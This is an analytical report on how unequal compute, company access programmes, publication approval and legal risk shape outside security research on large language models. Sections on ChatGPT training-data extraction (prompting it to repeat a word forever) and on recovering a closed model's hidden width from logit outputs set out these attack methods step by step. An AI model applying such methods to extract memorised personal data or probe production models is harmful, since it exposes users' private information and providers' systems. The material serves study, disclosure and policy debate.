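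A small group can therefore attack open-weight models, retrain them and test other people's defences on them. It has much more trouble studying how training makes a model vulnerable. For example, the cleanest test of whether removing dangerous texts from the training data makes a model safer is to train one model with the texts and another without them. Training both would take about five weeks on four GPUs if the models had a billion parameters. It would take more than ten years on four A100s if they had 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the result might still not hold for a frontier model.

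### How the gap grew

In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed called unequal access to computing the "compute divide". They studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology companies and elite universities had become more prominent at the main AI conferences since deep learning took off in 2012. The divide they described was between large companies and non-elite universities.

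According to Eastwood's summary, *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, a 2023 paper in *Science* by Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson found that companies now produced the largest AI models 96% of the time, and that their models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. In 2021 US government agencies other than the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research, the same amount Google spent on DeepMind in 2019 alone.

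*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most computing for their time, academic laboratories built about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, groups with company ties reported hardware five times as powerful as other groups did, although some company teams had no more than a typical academic.

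The gap has not closed since these studies. Allen and Taufer report that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such models, identified none from universities. In the 2026 AI Index, the companies' share is over 90%. According to a summary of the index by Fudan University, developers released 95 notable models in 2025, 80 of them without training code and only four as fully open source. This lack of openness may matter more for security research than the companies' share, because outsiders can't easily trace a flaw to a model's training if they don't know how its developer trained it.

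The number of notable models an institution produces shows that it can build them, but doesn't measure how well it finds their flaws. Even in research generally, it is uncertain how much computing contributes to influence. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that institutions with more computing power published more papers and received more citations, although the number of GPUs alone was only modestly related to citations. These institutions also tend to have more staff and better-known researchers, which may explain the difference instead.

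*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) studied papers from leading language-processing conferences. Papers with company authors reported more GPU capacity, but the study concluded that more computing does not ensure higher impact. Even in 2025, only about half of the papers stated both the type and number of GPUs, and those that did may not be typical. The two studies are compatible, since computing can help on average without guaranteeing an important paper. The Carnegie Mellon attack, for example, was influential but needed little computing.

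### Public computing

Governments have tried to narrow the gap by buying computers for researchers to share. In the United States, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. An older programme, ACCESS, gives researchers time on national computers and has served more than 2,000 institutions, but its current NSF award ends in 2027.

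The United Kingdom has its own AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) cites Isambard-AI, NAIRR and similar European projects as signs that governments consider shared computing essential to open research.

Public computers help most with jobs that are too big for one laboratory but far smaller than a frontier training run. An allocation of 1,000 A100s would cut the five-year job to eight days and make it practical to train a model twice to isolate the effect of one change. The illustrative frontier run would still take a single team 25 years with all 1,000 chips to itself.

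Even when a national computer is open to everyone, some universities use it more than others. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive category in the United States, made up about 71% of the users of the national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer point out that applying for and administering large grants also takes staff and time, which poorer universities lack. This fits Ahmed and Wahed's earlier finding that elite universities had kept up better than the rest.

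Besiroglu and colleagues want governments to reserve public computing for research that companies are likely to neglect, including the security and independent scrutiny of large models. This is a sensible priority because training another general-purpose model would use a lot of shared computing time and still leave universities far behind companies. But more computing only helps researchers study models they can download or build. To study a closed model, they need access from its developer.

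### Credits, seats and the authorisation gap

OpenAI and Anthropic support researchers mainly through credits and seats. Credits pay for queries that a researcher's own software sends to a model, which suits large automated tests. A seat is an account on a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, and is more useful for reading, coding and analysis. Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, examined these programmes in *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026), using the public terms available on 19 September 2026.

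| Company programme | What researchers get | Stated duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Credits | 1 year |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Seats | Not stated |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Credits | Not stated |
| Claude Team Plan for Scientists | Seats | 1 year |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Credits | Not stated |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Mixed | 1 year, or about 6 months for high-risk work |

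Lavinda also included the NAIRR pilot and three programmes run by universities or an academic consortium, making ten in all. She had expected many hidden conditions that a researcher's university would have to meet. An AI model checked the ten programmes twice, without access to its earlier answers, and each time found only three such conditions in total. Nine programmes clearly stated who could apply.

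The terms were much vaguer about what happens after an award. Six programmes did not specify how long access lasted, and seven reported nothing about whether recipients used it or what they achieved. A company can therefore announce how many seats it has given away without knowing how many scientists are using them. Anthropic, for instance, announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups in August 2026.

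Lavinda uses the term "authorization gap" for the distance between receiving access and having a university's permission to use it for the intended research. In eight or nine of the ten programmes, depending on the check, the terms did not establish a clear route from access to permission without further action by the university. That count includes possible and unclear obstacles as well as definite ones, and the first check found only one definite obstacle while the second found none. The two checks agreed on just five of the ten programmes, which is not much better than chance. The evidence supports the complaint that the documents are vague, but it does not show that most programmes leave researchers unable to proceed.

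Lavinda's second piece of evidence is her own experience at an unnamed US university. She had received a workspace with 25 seats and wanted to use it with student researchers, using only public or otherwise unrestricted information. Under university policy, staff had to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She reports that she asked whether the project was allowed and what approval it needed. The system created a ticket, but 18 days later she had received no decision, question or alternative route. The university had still not replied when she published the paper.

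This is a single case, which Lavinda chose deliberately and in which she was both the applicant and the author. The screenshots she kept do not show the date of her request. She does not claim to know how common such delays are or what the university was doing internally, and 18 days is not long for university administration. The case does show that a researcher can follow every published rule and still not know whether she may begin.

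A security group might well face a harder review than a chemist reading public papers, since it would be asking to produce harmful answers on purpose. Credits do not settle whether the work is allowed, and the company's terms of service still apply to the account. An open-weight model avoids part of the problem because a group can run it on its own computers without an outside account. This is another reason small models remain useful to academics, even when the public uses other models.

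### What credits leave out

Even with unlimited credits, a researcher could not have developed the 2023 attack directly on ChatGPT, because the search needs a model's parameters and credits buy only its replies. The researchers ran the search on Vicuna instead. Researchers can sometimes develop an attack from replies alone, as AISI and Oxford did in 2026, but they are left guessing why it works and whether a small change to the model would stop it.

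Credits don't provide training data either. The researchers who extracted books from commercial models could compare the replies with books they already had, but they could not search the training data for everything else a model might have memorised, such as private messages or medical records.

Outsiders also lack logs of real users' conversations, so even with unlimited credits they could not check the refusal rates Anthropic reports for its filters.

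Finally, ordinary credits give access to the model with its safeguards on. If the model refuses a dangerous question, the researcher can't tell whether it could have answered it. Without an unprotected version for comparison, it is also hard to measure how much a jailbreak weakens the model's abilities. A university can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, but this shows only what that model can answer. Companies give some verified or selected organisations wider access, including to restricted cyber models, but under separate arrangements.

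Chesterman and Loy argue that universities should stop trying to compete with companies at the frontier and concentrate on judging research and keeping knowledge trustworthy. Academics have done this kind of work well in security, but judging a system can be expensive too. Thompson told Eastwood that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build a different model for comparison, which takes resources. Such an audit also requires evidence that the company may not want to share.

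Besiroglu and colleagues recommend third-party audits and "structured access", in which a company lets outsiders study a closed model under controlled conditions. A company could let a university group run approved experiments on its servers and take away the results but not the parameters. This would protect the company's property, reduce the risk of a leak, and give academics much better evidence than credits do. But the company would still decide who takes part and which experiments to approve.

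## Google DeepMind and the approval of papers about security flaws

Companies control what their own researchers publish as well as what outsiders can study. In 2023 and 2024, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published two studies that exposed flaws in OpenAI's products. By April 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, DeepMind had blocked another paper about flaws in ChatGPT. Nicholas Carlini, who helped lead both studies, had announced a month earlier that he was leaving DeepMind because it had become too hard to get security papers approved.

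### Recovering ChatGPT's training data

Language models memorise some of the text they are trained on. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered such text from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word endlessly. The chatbot eventually began producing unrelated text, a small part of which was copied exactly from its training data. Seven of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind. Three of those seven also had university affiliations, as did the other three authors.

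The team had to prove that the text was real, because OpenAI keeps its training data secret and chatbots can invent plausible passages. The researchers combined four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte reference set and counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row exactly matched text in that set. The analysis took three weeks on one large server.

The team spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. About 17% of the replies it checked contained personal information that ChatGPT had memorised, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

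The true total is probably much larger. The team searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150, but the reference set contained only 70. A statistical estimate put the minimum at 1.5 million passages of 50 tokens. If ChatGPT followed the same pattern as GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, the total would be hundreds of millions of passages, or about a gigabyte of text. This last figure is a rough guess based on a single comparison, but the confirmed passages were serious on their own.

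Standard tests had missed the problem. When the team used random prompts, which worked well on open models, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output came from copied passages. The team also gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages that it had already produced under the attack. It completed only 3.5% of them, while a related OpenAI model without conversational training completed 75%. Training ChatGPT to behave like an assistant had apparently hidden the memorised text without removing it. Outsiders could have found the problem more easily in the model from before that training, but OpenAI had not released it.

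Nasr's team discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. The Carnegie Mellon group had given companies only a few days' notice of its jailbreaks that summer. Nasr's team thanked OpenAI for working with it on a fix. Several other people had come across the same trick in early August but had not realised that the strange text came from the training data.

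404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that, after the study appeared, ChatGPT began to flag requests to repeat a word forever as violations of its terms. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation of its terms* noted that the written terms did not explicitly prohibit such requests. Blocking them stops this attack, but the memorised text presumably stays in the model. The warning could also deter honest researchers from checking whether the fix works, particularly if they fear losing their accounts.

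### Measuring a closed model from outside

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered part of a model itself. Just before it chooses a token, a language model has summarised the preceding text in a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The length of this list is the model's width, which gives a rough idea of its total size. The model multiplies the hidden vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

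$$\mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{g}$$

Here **g** is the hidden vector, with *h* numbers, and **z** is the list of scores, with one number for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. The matrix *W* therefore has *l* rows and *h* columns. The vocabulary is much larger than the width *h*. For example, GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the LLaMA family of open-weight models has widths from 4,096 to 8,192.

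The attack depends on this difference in size. Suppose an outsider collects the scores for *n* prompts and puts them side by side as the columns of a matrix *Q*. If *G* is the matrix of the corresponding hidden vectors, then

$$Q = WG, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le h$$

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning none is a combination of the others. Each column of *Q* may contain 100,000 scores, but the model computed them all from only *h* numbers, so *Q* can't have more than *h* independent columns. With enough varied prompts, the rank almost always reaches *h*.

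A toy model with a vocabulary of four words and a width of two shows how this works. Let the rows of its matrix be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). The outsider sees only the last column of this table:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Scores for the four words |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

The scores for C are exactly twice those for A plus those for B. Any further prompt would also give a combination of A and B, so the rank stays at two. The outsider therefore learns the width without seeing the matrix or any hidden vector. An outsider can also recover the matrix from the scores, though not completely. For instance, doubling every number in the matrix and halving every hidden vector would produce the same scores, so an outsider cannot tell the two versions apart.

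Computers round numbers, so later columns never exactly match a combination of earlier ones. The team therefore looked for the point at which new columns stopped adding anything larger than rounding error. It tested this on six open models whose widths it already knew, and for five of them the result was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, the result was 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

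Commercial services did not show customers every score. OpenAI's service gave probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers control a model's output by raising or lowering the scores of tokens they chose. The team could reconstruct the full list of scores by combining these two features over many queries. It tried the attack on five OpenAI models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final matrix |
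|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. Carlini and colleagues wrote in one sentence that both attacks worked on all five models, but according to their notes to the results, they did not recover the matrix for the last three, to protect those models' security. The attack reaches only the final layer, and the team saw no obvious way to extend it to the rest of the model. They wrote that learning this layer appeared to have "no immediate practical consequences". Their main contribution was to show that a closed service could leak exact information about its model for a few dollars.

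OpenAI approved this study of its models' weaknesses in advance, checked the results, and employed one of the fourteen authors, Eric Wallace. In return, the team deleted the data it had extracted and agreed not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. Nine of the authors worked at Google DeepMind. Google's PaLM 2 was vulnerable to the same attack, but the published results cover only OpenAI's models because the team had advance permission for no other commercial models. DeepMind's researchers could therefore report detailed results for a competitor's models but not for their own employer's.

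Google and OpenAI both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Every fix makes the service somewhat less useful to customers, since the features that leaked the information also had legitimate uses. Carlini's team suggested, among other fixes, forbidding customers from using both features in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times more expensive. Another group, Finlayson and colleagues, discovered the vulnerability at about the same time. Carlini's team took this as evidence that criminals could have found it too, and that staying silent would not have kept users safe.

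### The 2025 restrictions

On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Certain papers now faced a six-month embargo, and researchers needed several approvals to publish, according to Investing.com's summary of the article, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

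The embargo applied to work on generative AI that the company considered strategic. In *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Márquez recounts that one researcher who spoke to the newspaper could not imagine DeepMind releasing the Transformer paper today. In that 2017 paper, Google researchers described the design on which OpenAI later built its GPT models. A company has a commercial reason to delay such a paper, but this reason does not apply to most papers about security flaws, which give competitors little help in building a better product.

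Nevertheless, DeepMind reportedly blocked a paper that revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT and another that compared Gemini, Google's main family of models, unfavourably with GPT-4. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocked work on other companies' flaws because it did not want to appear "hostile". Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* likewise summarises the article as saying that DeepMind held back research on weaknesses in both Google's and OpenAI's models.

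DeepMind replied that it follows coordinated disclosure when its researchers find security flaws, according to *Shifting Tides*, a joshuaberkowitz.us blog summary of the *Financial Times* article. DeepMind also said that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that the new process saved researchers from wasting effort on work they could not release. According to ITdaily, it acknowledged that the policy had changed.

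The reply about disclosure would explain a delay but not a permanent refusal. DeepMind was right to hold the paper back if OpenAI had not yet repaired the flaws, but if they were already fixed and DeepMind still refused because it did not want to look hostile, disclosure policy was not the reason. Outsiders would need to know whether and when OpenAI fixed the flaws to tell which happened. The main allegations also come from anonymous people, some of whom had left the company and may have been unhappy with it.

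The restrictions did not block every paper about security flaws. ITdaily traces the change in policy to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, but the studies of ChatGPT's training data and of OpenAI's hidden layers both came out after that merger. Carlini's account of his departure suggests how such papers could still appear.

### Why Carlini left

Carlini had joined Google Brain in 2018, straight after his doctorate. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), posted on his website on 5 March, he acknowledged that DeepMind might not look restrictive to outsiders, since he had kept publishing, but said he had done so only by forcing his papers through "regardless of what the rules say". He disagreed with DeepMind's leaders but praised his colleagues and immediate managers.

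He described two beliefs about publication that he thought the leaders did not share. The first was that research on flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field still has so much to learn that researchers need each other's results. The second was that scientific papers should be written for scientists, without the promotion found in press releases or the hedging found in legal documents. He wrote that because the leaders disagreed, getting a paper approved had become considerably harder over several years. He did not describe particular disputes, so readers cannot judge whether the company had good reasons in any of them.

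His second belief concerns control that is hard to see from outside, because a company can approve a paper but ask for softer wording, and the public will never see the original. Counting blocked papers would miss this, along with the work of researchers who gave up earlier than Carlini did or avoided risky subjects. One of the *Financial Times*'s sources called being unable to publish a "career killer". Junior researchers need publications to get their next job, and they have much less power to ignore the rules.

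Carlini chose to spend a year at Anthropic rather than found a security nonprofit, for which he had several potential funders, or apply for a university post, which he had briefly considered. Mainly, he thought he could do more good in the near term at a company that trains large models, because he could influence their design before release. He also believed he was better at technical work than at advising other people's projects, which takes up much of a professor's time. He could also leave Anthropic after two months without harming anyone else, whereas a nonprofit or a university post would have required a commitment of at least two or three years.

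After more than twenty hours of conversations with Anthropic's staff, from its founders to junior researchers, he concluded that the company shared his views on publishing security work. It kept its methods for training better models private but treated safety as research that everyone needed. He admitted that he had received "some special treatment" and did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances. He also advised readers never to trust a company completely.

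Bagchi used Carlini's departure from DeepMind to support his case for universities. The departure supports his point that companies can restrict security researchers, but it weakens his conclusion that they belong in universities, because Carlini left for another company. He expected to publish freely there and have more influence than he would have had as a professor.

Carlini, however, could negotiate assurances that most applicants would not get, and a company that makes promises to one famous researcher has not necessarily changed its rules for everyone else. At a university, the freedom to publish depends much less on fame. A doctoral student who finds a flaw in a commercial chatbot doesn't normally need a product manager's permission to publish it. This advantage weakens when the student works with company researchers, as university researchers did in both extraction studies, because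 the company can delay the whole paper by withholding approval from its employees.

Neither study needed a company's resources. A university group could have paid for $200 of queries and run a server for three weeks, and finding the widths of the three older OpenAI models cost only $5 in total. The attacks depended mainly on the researchers' skill and on OpenAI's willingness to cooperate. DeepMind contributed by employing many of the people with that skill. If they cannot publish there, universities could do the same work, provided they can attract or train researchers with the same skill.

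### What the three companies publish

Google's public position is more open than the *Financial Times* account suggests. In October 2024 Phil Venables, then head of security at Google Cloud, argued that AI companies should share research on vulnerabilities in their own technology. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Venables (2024) also discussed new AI flaws that Google's security teams had found and helped to fix. Google Cloud and DeepMind are separate parts of the company, so the security staff may have been more willing to publish than the people who approved DeepMind's papers.

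DeepMind also kept publishing on the security of its own models. In May 2025 it released a white paper on protecting Gemini 2.5 from prompt injections, as Florian (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind reveals new strategy to defend Gemini 2.5 AI*. But a paper about a new defence makes better publicity than a comparison in which Google's model does worse. Nolan (2025) also reported, in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that 60 UK lawmakers had accused DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges by delaying the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

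OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that its employees or AI agents find in other people's software, both open-source and commercial. The policy suits software flaws like the one Big Sleep found in SQLite. It is less clear how it would apply to a weakness in a competitor's chatbot, which may come from the model's training and have no faulty line of code to repair. OpenAI's conduct in the 2024 study was more informative, because the company helped outsiders demonstrate a flaw in its own service but kept some of the results secret.

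Anthropic has come closest to the openness that Carlini hoped for, at least about its own filters, whose earlier flaws it disclosed in 2026. Its public comments about competitors have been more self-interested. In June 2026, after a US government order led it to take its Fable 5 model offline, Anthropic said that the jailbreak behind the order could also affect other major models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Sherwood News reported. This may have been true and useful, but Anthropic was defending its own product.

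Researchers at all three companies also worked together on the 2025 study of twelve defences. Joint work makes it harder to dismiss a paper as an attack on a competitor, because employees of every company are among its authors. Joint work may also make companies more cautious, since a paper with authors at three companies may need three approvals.

### Whom secrecy protects

Carlini and colleagues note that companies commonly cite both competition and safety to explain their secrecy about models. The two motives can lead to the same decision, but they should produce different patterns over time. A company that keeps quiet to protect users should publish once a fix is in place, and should treat its own flaws the same way as a competitor's. A company that is protecting its product will hold back embarrassing results even when attackers couldn't use them.

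By this standard, blocking an unfavourable comparison between Gemini and GPT-4 protected only the product. Customers might have used the comparison to choose a better model, while an attacker would probably have learned very little. Refusing to publish flaws in ChatGPT is harder to judge. A delay would protect users until OpenAI had fixed them. There is also a reasonable argument for avoiding unnecessary hostility, since companies that test each other's products need some goodwill. OpenAI might not have permitted the 2024 study if it had expected DeepMind to use the results as advertising. But the sensible way to keep that goodwill is to give notice and write fairly, as both extraction teams did. Suppressing the work leaves customers with a false idea of how safe the product is.

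Knowing the withheld widths of the GPT-3.5 models might help an attacker a little, and it might help a competitor estimate the models' size. Carlini's team was willing to publish the older models' widths because OpenAI had retired those models, which is consistent with either a security or a commercial motive for withholding the others. The public lost almost nothing from the compromise, because readers could still learn how the attack worked and that it had succeeded.

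Secrecy is easiest to justify when a flaw cannot be fully repaired, as with ChatGPT's memorised text. Publishing the method might have encouraged attackers to look for variations. But several people had already found the trick, and many of those whose details were at risk may never have used ChatGPT. Other developers also needed to learn that conversational training could hide memorised data from standard tests. Nasr and colleagues warned them not to use language models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards, and this warning would have been much less convincing without the evidence.

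An outside researcher can give a company a deadline to fix a flaw before publication, as the team that studied ChatGPT did when it gave OpenAI 90 days. An employee who finds a flaw in the employer's model usually can't, because the company decides both when to fix the flaw and when the paper is ready. The risk that a paper will be held back is greatest if the people who approve papers are also responsible for selling the product.

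This question became more pressing at DeepMind in August 2026, when Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting directly to Google's chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling of Google's DeepMind*, quotes engineers who saw the change in leadership as a loss of independence, in a year when several prominent researchers left. Google said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

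According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary on LessWrong, Hassabis wants a standards body within the US government to oversee companies that build frontier models and ensure that vulnerabilities are addressed before and after release. Such a body could set deadlines for companies that now set their own. This would be only a partial remedy unless the body could also require publication, because a company could fix a flaw to the government's satisfaction without ever telling the public or other researchers about it.

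## Legal risk and safe harbours for outside researchers

An outside researcher can publish a paper about a closed model without any company's approval, but needs an account to test the model. To open one, the researcher must accept the developer's terms of service, which usually forbid the attacks that a security study consists of. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) and found that the terms of popular systems ruled out jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards. A developer can enforce its terms by closing the account or suing.

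### What has happened and what researchers fear

Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper omits most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell how many suspensions there were or what the researchers had done.

The paper describes only one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who had tested Midjourney's image generator for "visual plagiarism". Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and the company's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. A suspension can also disrupt a university group's other projects if they depend on the same account. In 2024 the paper reported evidence of an appeals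 process at only three of the seven companies.

So far, outside researchers fear lawsuits but have not faced them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-misuse law, lets a company sue someone who enters a computer without authorisation or exceeds their authorised access. A developer could argue that its terms set the limits of access and that a jailbreak exceeds them, although it is uncertain how the law applies to attacks on AI models. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. To use it, a developer would have to argue that a chatbot's safeguards are such a measure.

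The paper's examples of lawsuits and threats against researchers come from ordinary computer security and social media research. Its closest AI example is the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence. Although the newspaper was a litigant, not an academic reporting a flaw, the accusation shows that a developer was willing to describe unwelcome testing as hacking. Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has been not to charge good-faith security researchers, but companies can still sue them.

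Fear of legal action can change research even if nobody sues. In informal conversations, the researchers who wrote the paper and their colleagues described choosing milder attacks, studying text instead of images, and sharing sensitive results only with close contacts. These conversations left out anyone who had given up at the start, so the deterrent may be stronger than the paper suggests, but the paper does not measure it.

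### Two promises

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary promises, and an open letter made the same request in March 2024. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules, to treat that research as authorised under computer-misuse law, and to waive any terms that forbid it. The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts. The company would try not to penalise researchers, would explain and review suspensions, and would restore accounts it closed by mistake.

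In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Several companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as a bug that gives access to someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This weakens the protection for researchers whose findings embarrass the company, because the same company judges their conduct. The campaigners therefore wanted researchers to be able to justify their conduct before a court. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though the campaigners thought the wording left its scope somewhat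 unclear.

One of the proposed duties would have obstructed important research. It would require researchers who come across other people's private data to stop testing, report the flaw at once and delete every copy. Under this rule, Nasr and colleagues would have had to stop at the first email address ChatGPT produced, and could not have shown how much the model had memorised. Studies of data extraction would need a specific exception, with rules for storing and deleting the data collected.

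A company's promise also cannot protect anyone from criminal law. This is a practical problem for researchers who test image models, because producing some kinds of images is a crime whatever the purpose. The campaigners want governments to provide guidance and, where appropriate, protection for such tests.

### The copyright exemption

The campaign also tried to remove one of the legal threats. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201, and one request in the 2024 round was to exempt research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including their biases. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the office must consult, supported the request, as it confirmed in its account of the proceeding. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that NTIA favoured an exemption modelled on the one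 for security research.

The Copyright Office refused the request in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, accepted that the trustworthiness of AI mattered but thought legislators or another agency might be better suited to address it. She attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their online platforms, not to section 1201. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* quotes the rule's statement that an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns". Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision was not a judgement on the research itself, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted all of Perlmutter's recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final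 Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

Perlmutter's reasoning follows from the rule that any request can succeed only if the ban on circumvention itself causes the harm. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) shows her applying this test in the same round to scholars who use computers to analyse large collections of books and films, and who wanted to share their collections with other universities. She found that the expense of preparing the material held back outside researchers more than the ban did, but she allowed them secure access because the wording of the existing exemption had also been an obstacle.

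Perlmutter was right about account closures. Midjourney could have suspended Southen whatever copyright law said, and an exemption would not have restored his account. Her argument is weaker for the fear of lawsuits, because an exemption would have removed one of the claims a developer could bring, though claims under computer-misuse law and for breach of contract would have remained. The refusal therefore hurt researchers less than it might seem, and a safe-harbour promise from the companies would have protected them from more of these risks than an exemption.

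The existing exemption for good-faith security research remains in force, and nobody opposed its renewal, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. It less clearly helps someone studying a chatbot's biases, which may not count as a security flaw. The next round of exemption reviews is due in 2027.

Researchers were still asking for protection in 2026, when *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) recommended that governments and developers create safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, provided that those protected follow established best practice. New rules, notably in the European Union, have begun to require reports of AI incidents, but these reporting duties do not give outsiders permission to look for flaws.

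### Where to send a report

Researchers who are willing to take the legal risk also need somewhere to report the flaws they find. In 2025 many of the same campaigners published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* with co-authors from software security, law and policy. Two of them work at HackerOne, the bounty company that ran Anthropic's first test of its filters. Cohen and Sherrets summarise the proposals in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*: standard flaw reports, clear rules for testers, disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and a central hub to collect reports and pass them on. They also say that HackerOne supported the copyright exemption and urged the Justice Department to extend its policy to AI research. HackerOne makes money from disclosure programmes, so it has a commercial interest in more of them, though this doesn't make the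 proposals less sensible.

The hub matters because one flaw can affect several companies, as the Carnegie Mellon jailbreaks did in 2023. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 flaw-reporting systems and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so a researcher who wants every affected company to know has to write to each one. The forms range from seven fields, for OpenAI's bounty programme, to 53, for one run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Nine of the 12 systems allow public disclosure, but only three let the reporter stay anonymous, which matters to someone who fears losing an account. Many AI researchers the team interviewed did not know that the OpenAI and Anthropic channels existed.

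The team built a single form to replace this duplication. It has six required questions and produces a report that the researcher can download or send to several developers, databases and government bodies at once. The team consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and some recipients agreed to connect their systems to the form. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and the team corrected the problems they pointed out. No one yet knows whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, and it cannot make a company accept a report about something the company does not regard as a flaw.

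### What AI vendors accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, examines what companies do accept. It covers 264 companies that sell AI products, taken from lists by Gartner, a market research firm. The researchers searched bounty platforms, search engines and each company's website for disclosure policies. They found 168 policies, 48 of which mentioned AI flaws. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and largely agreed. The team also used archived web pages to trace changes from 2018 to August 2025.

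| Group | What the company does | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Encourages AI reports and explains the rules | 9 | 3% |
| Proactive | Adds AI products or flaws to its general policy | 29 | 11% |
| Proactive | Takes AI reports through a separate, unpaid channel | 8 | 3% |
| Silent | Has a channel but does not mention AI in its policy | 115 | 44% |
| Restrictive | Explicitly rejects AI reports | 7 | 3% |
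| Restrictive | Has no channel that the team could find | 96 | 36% |

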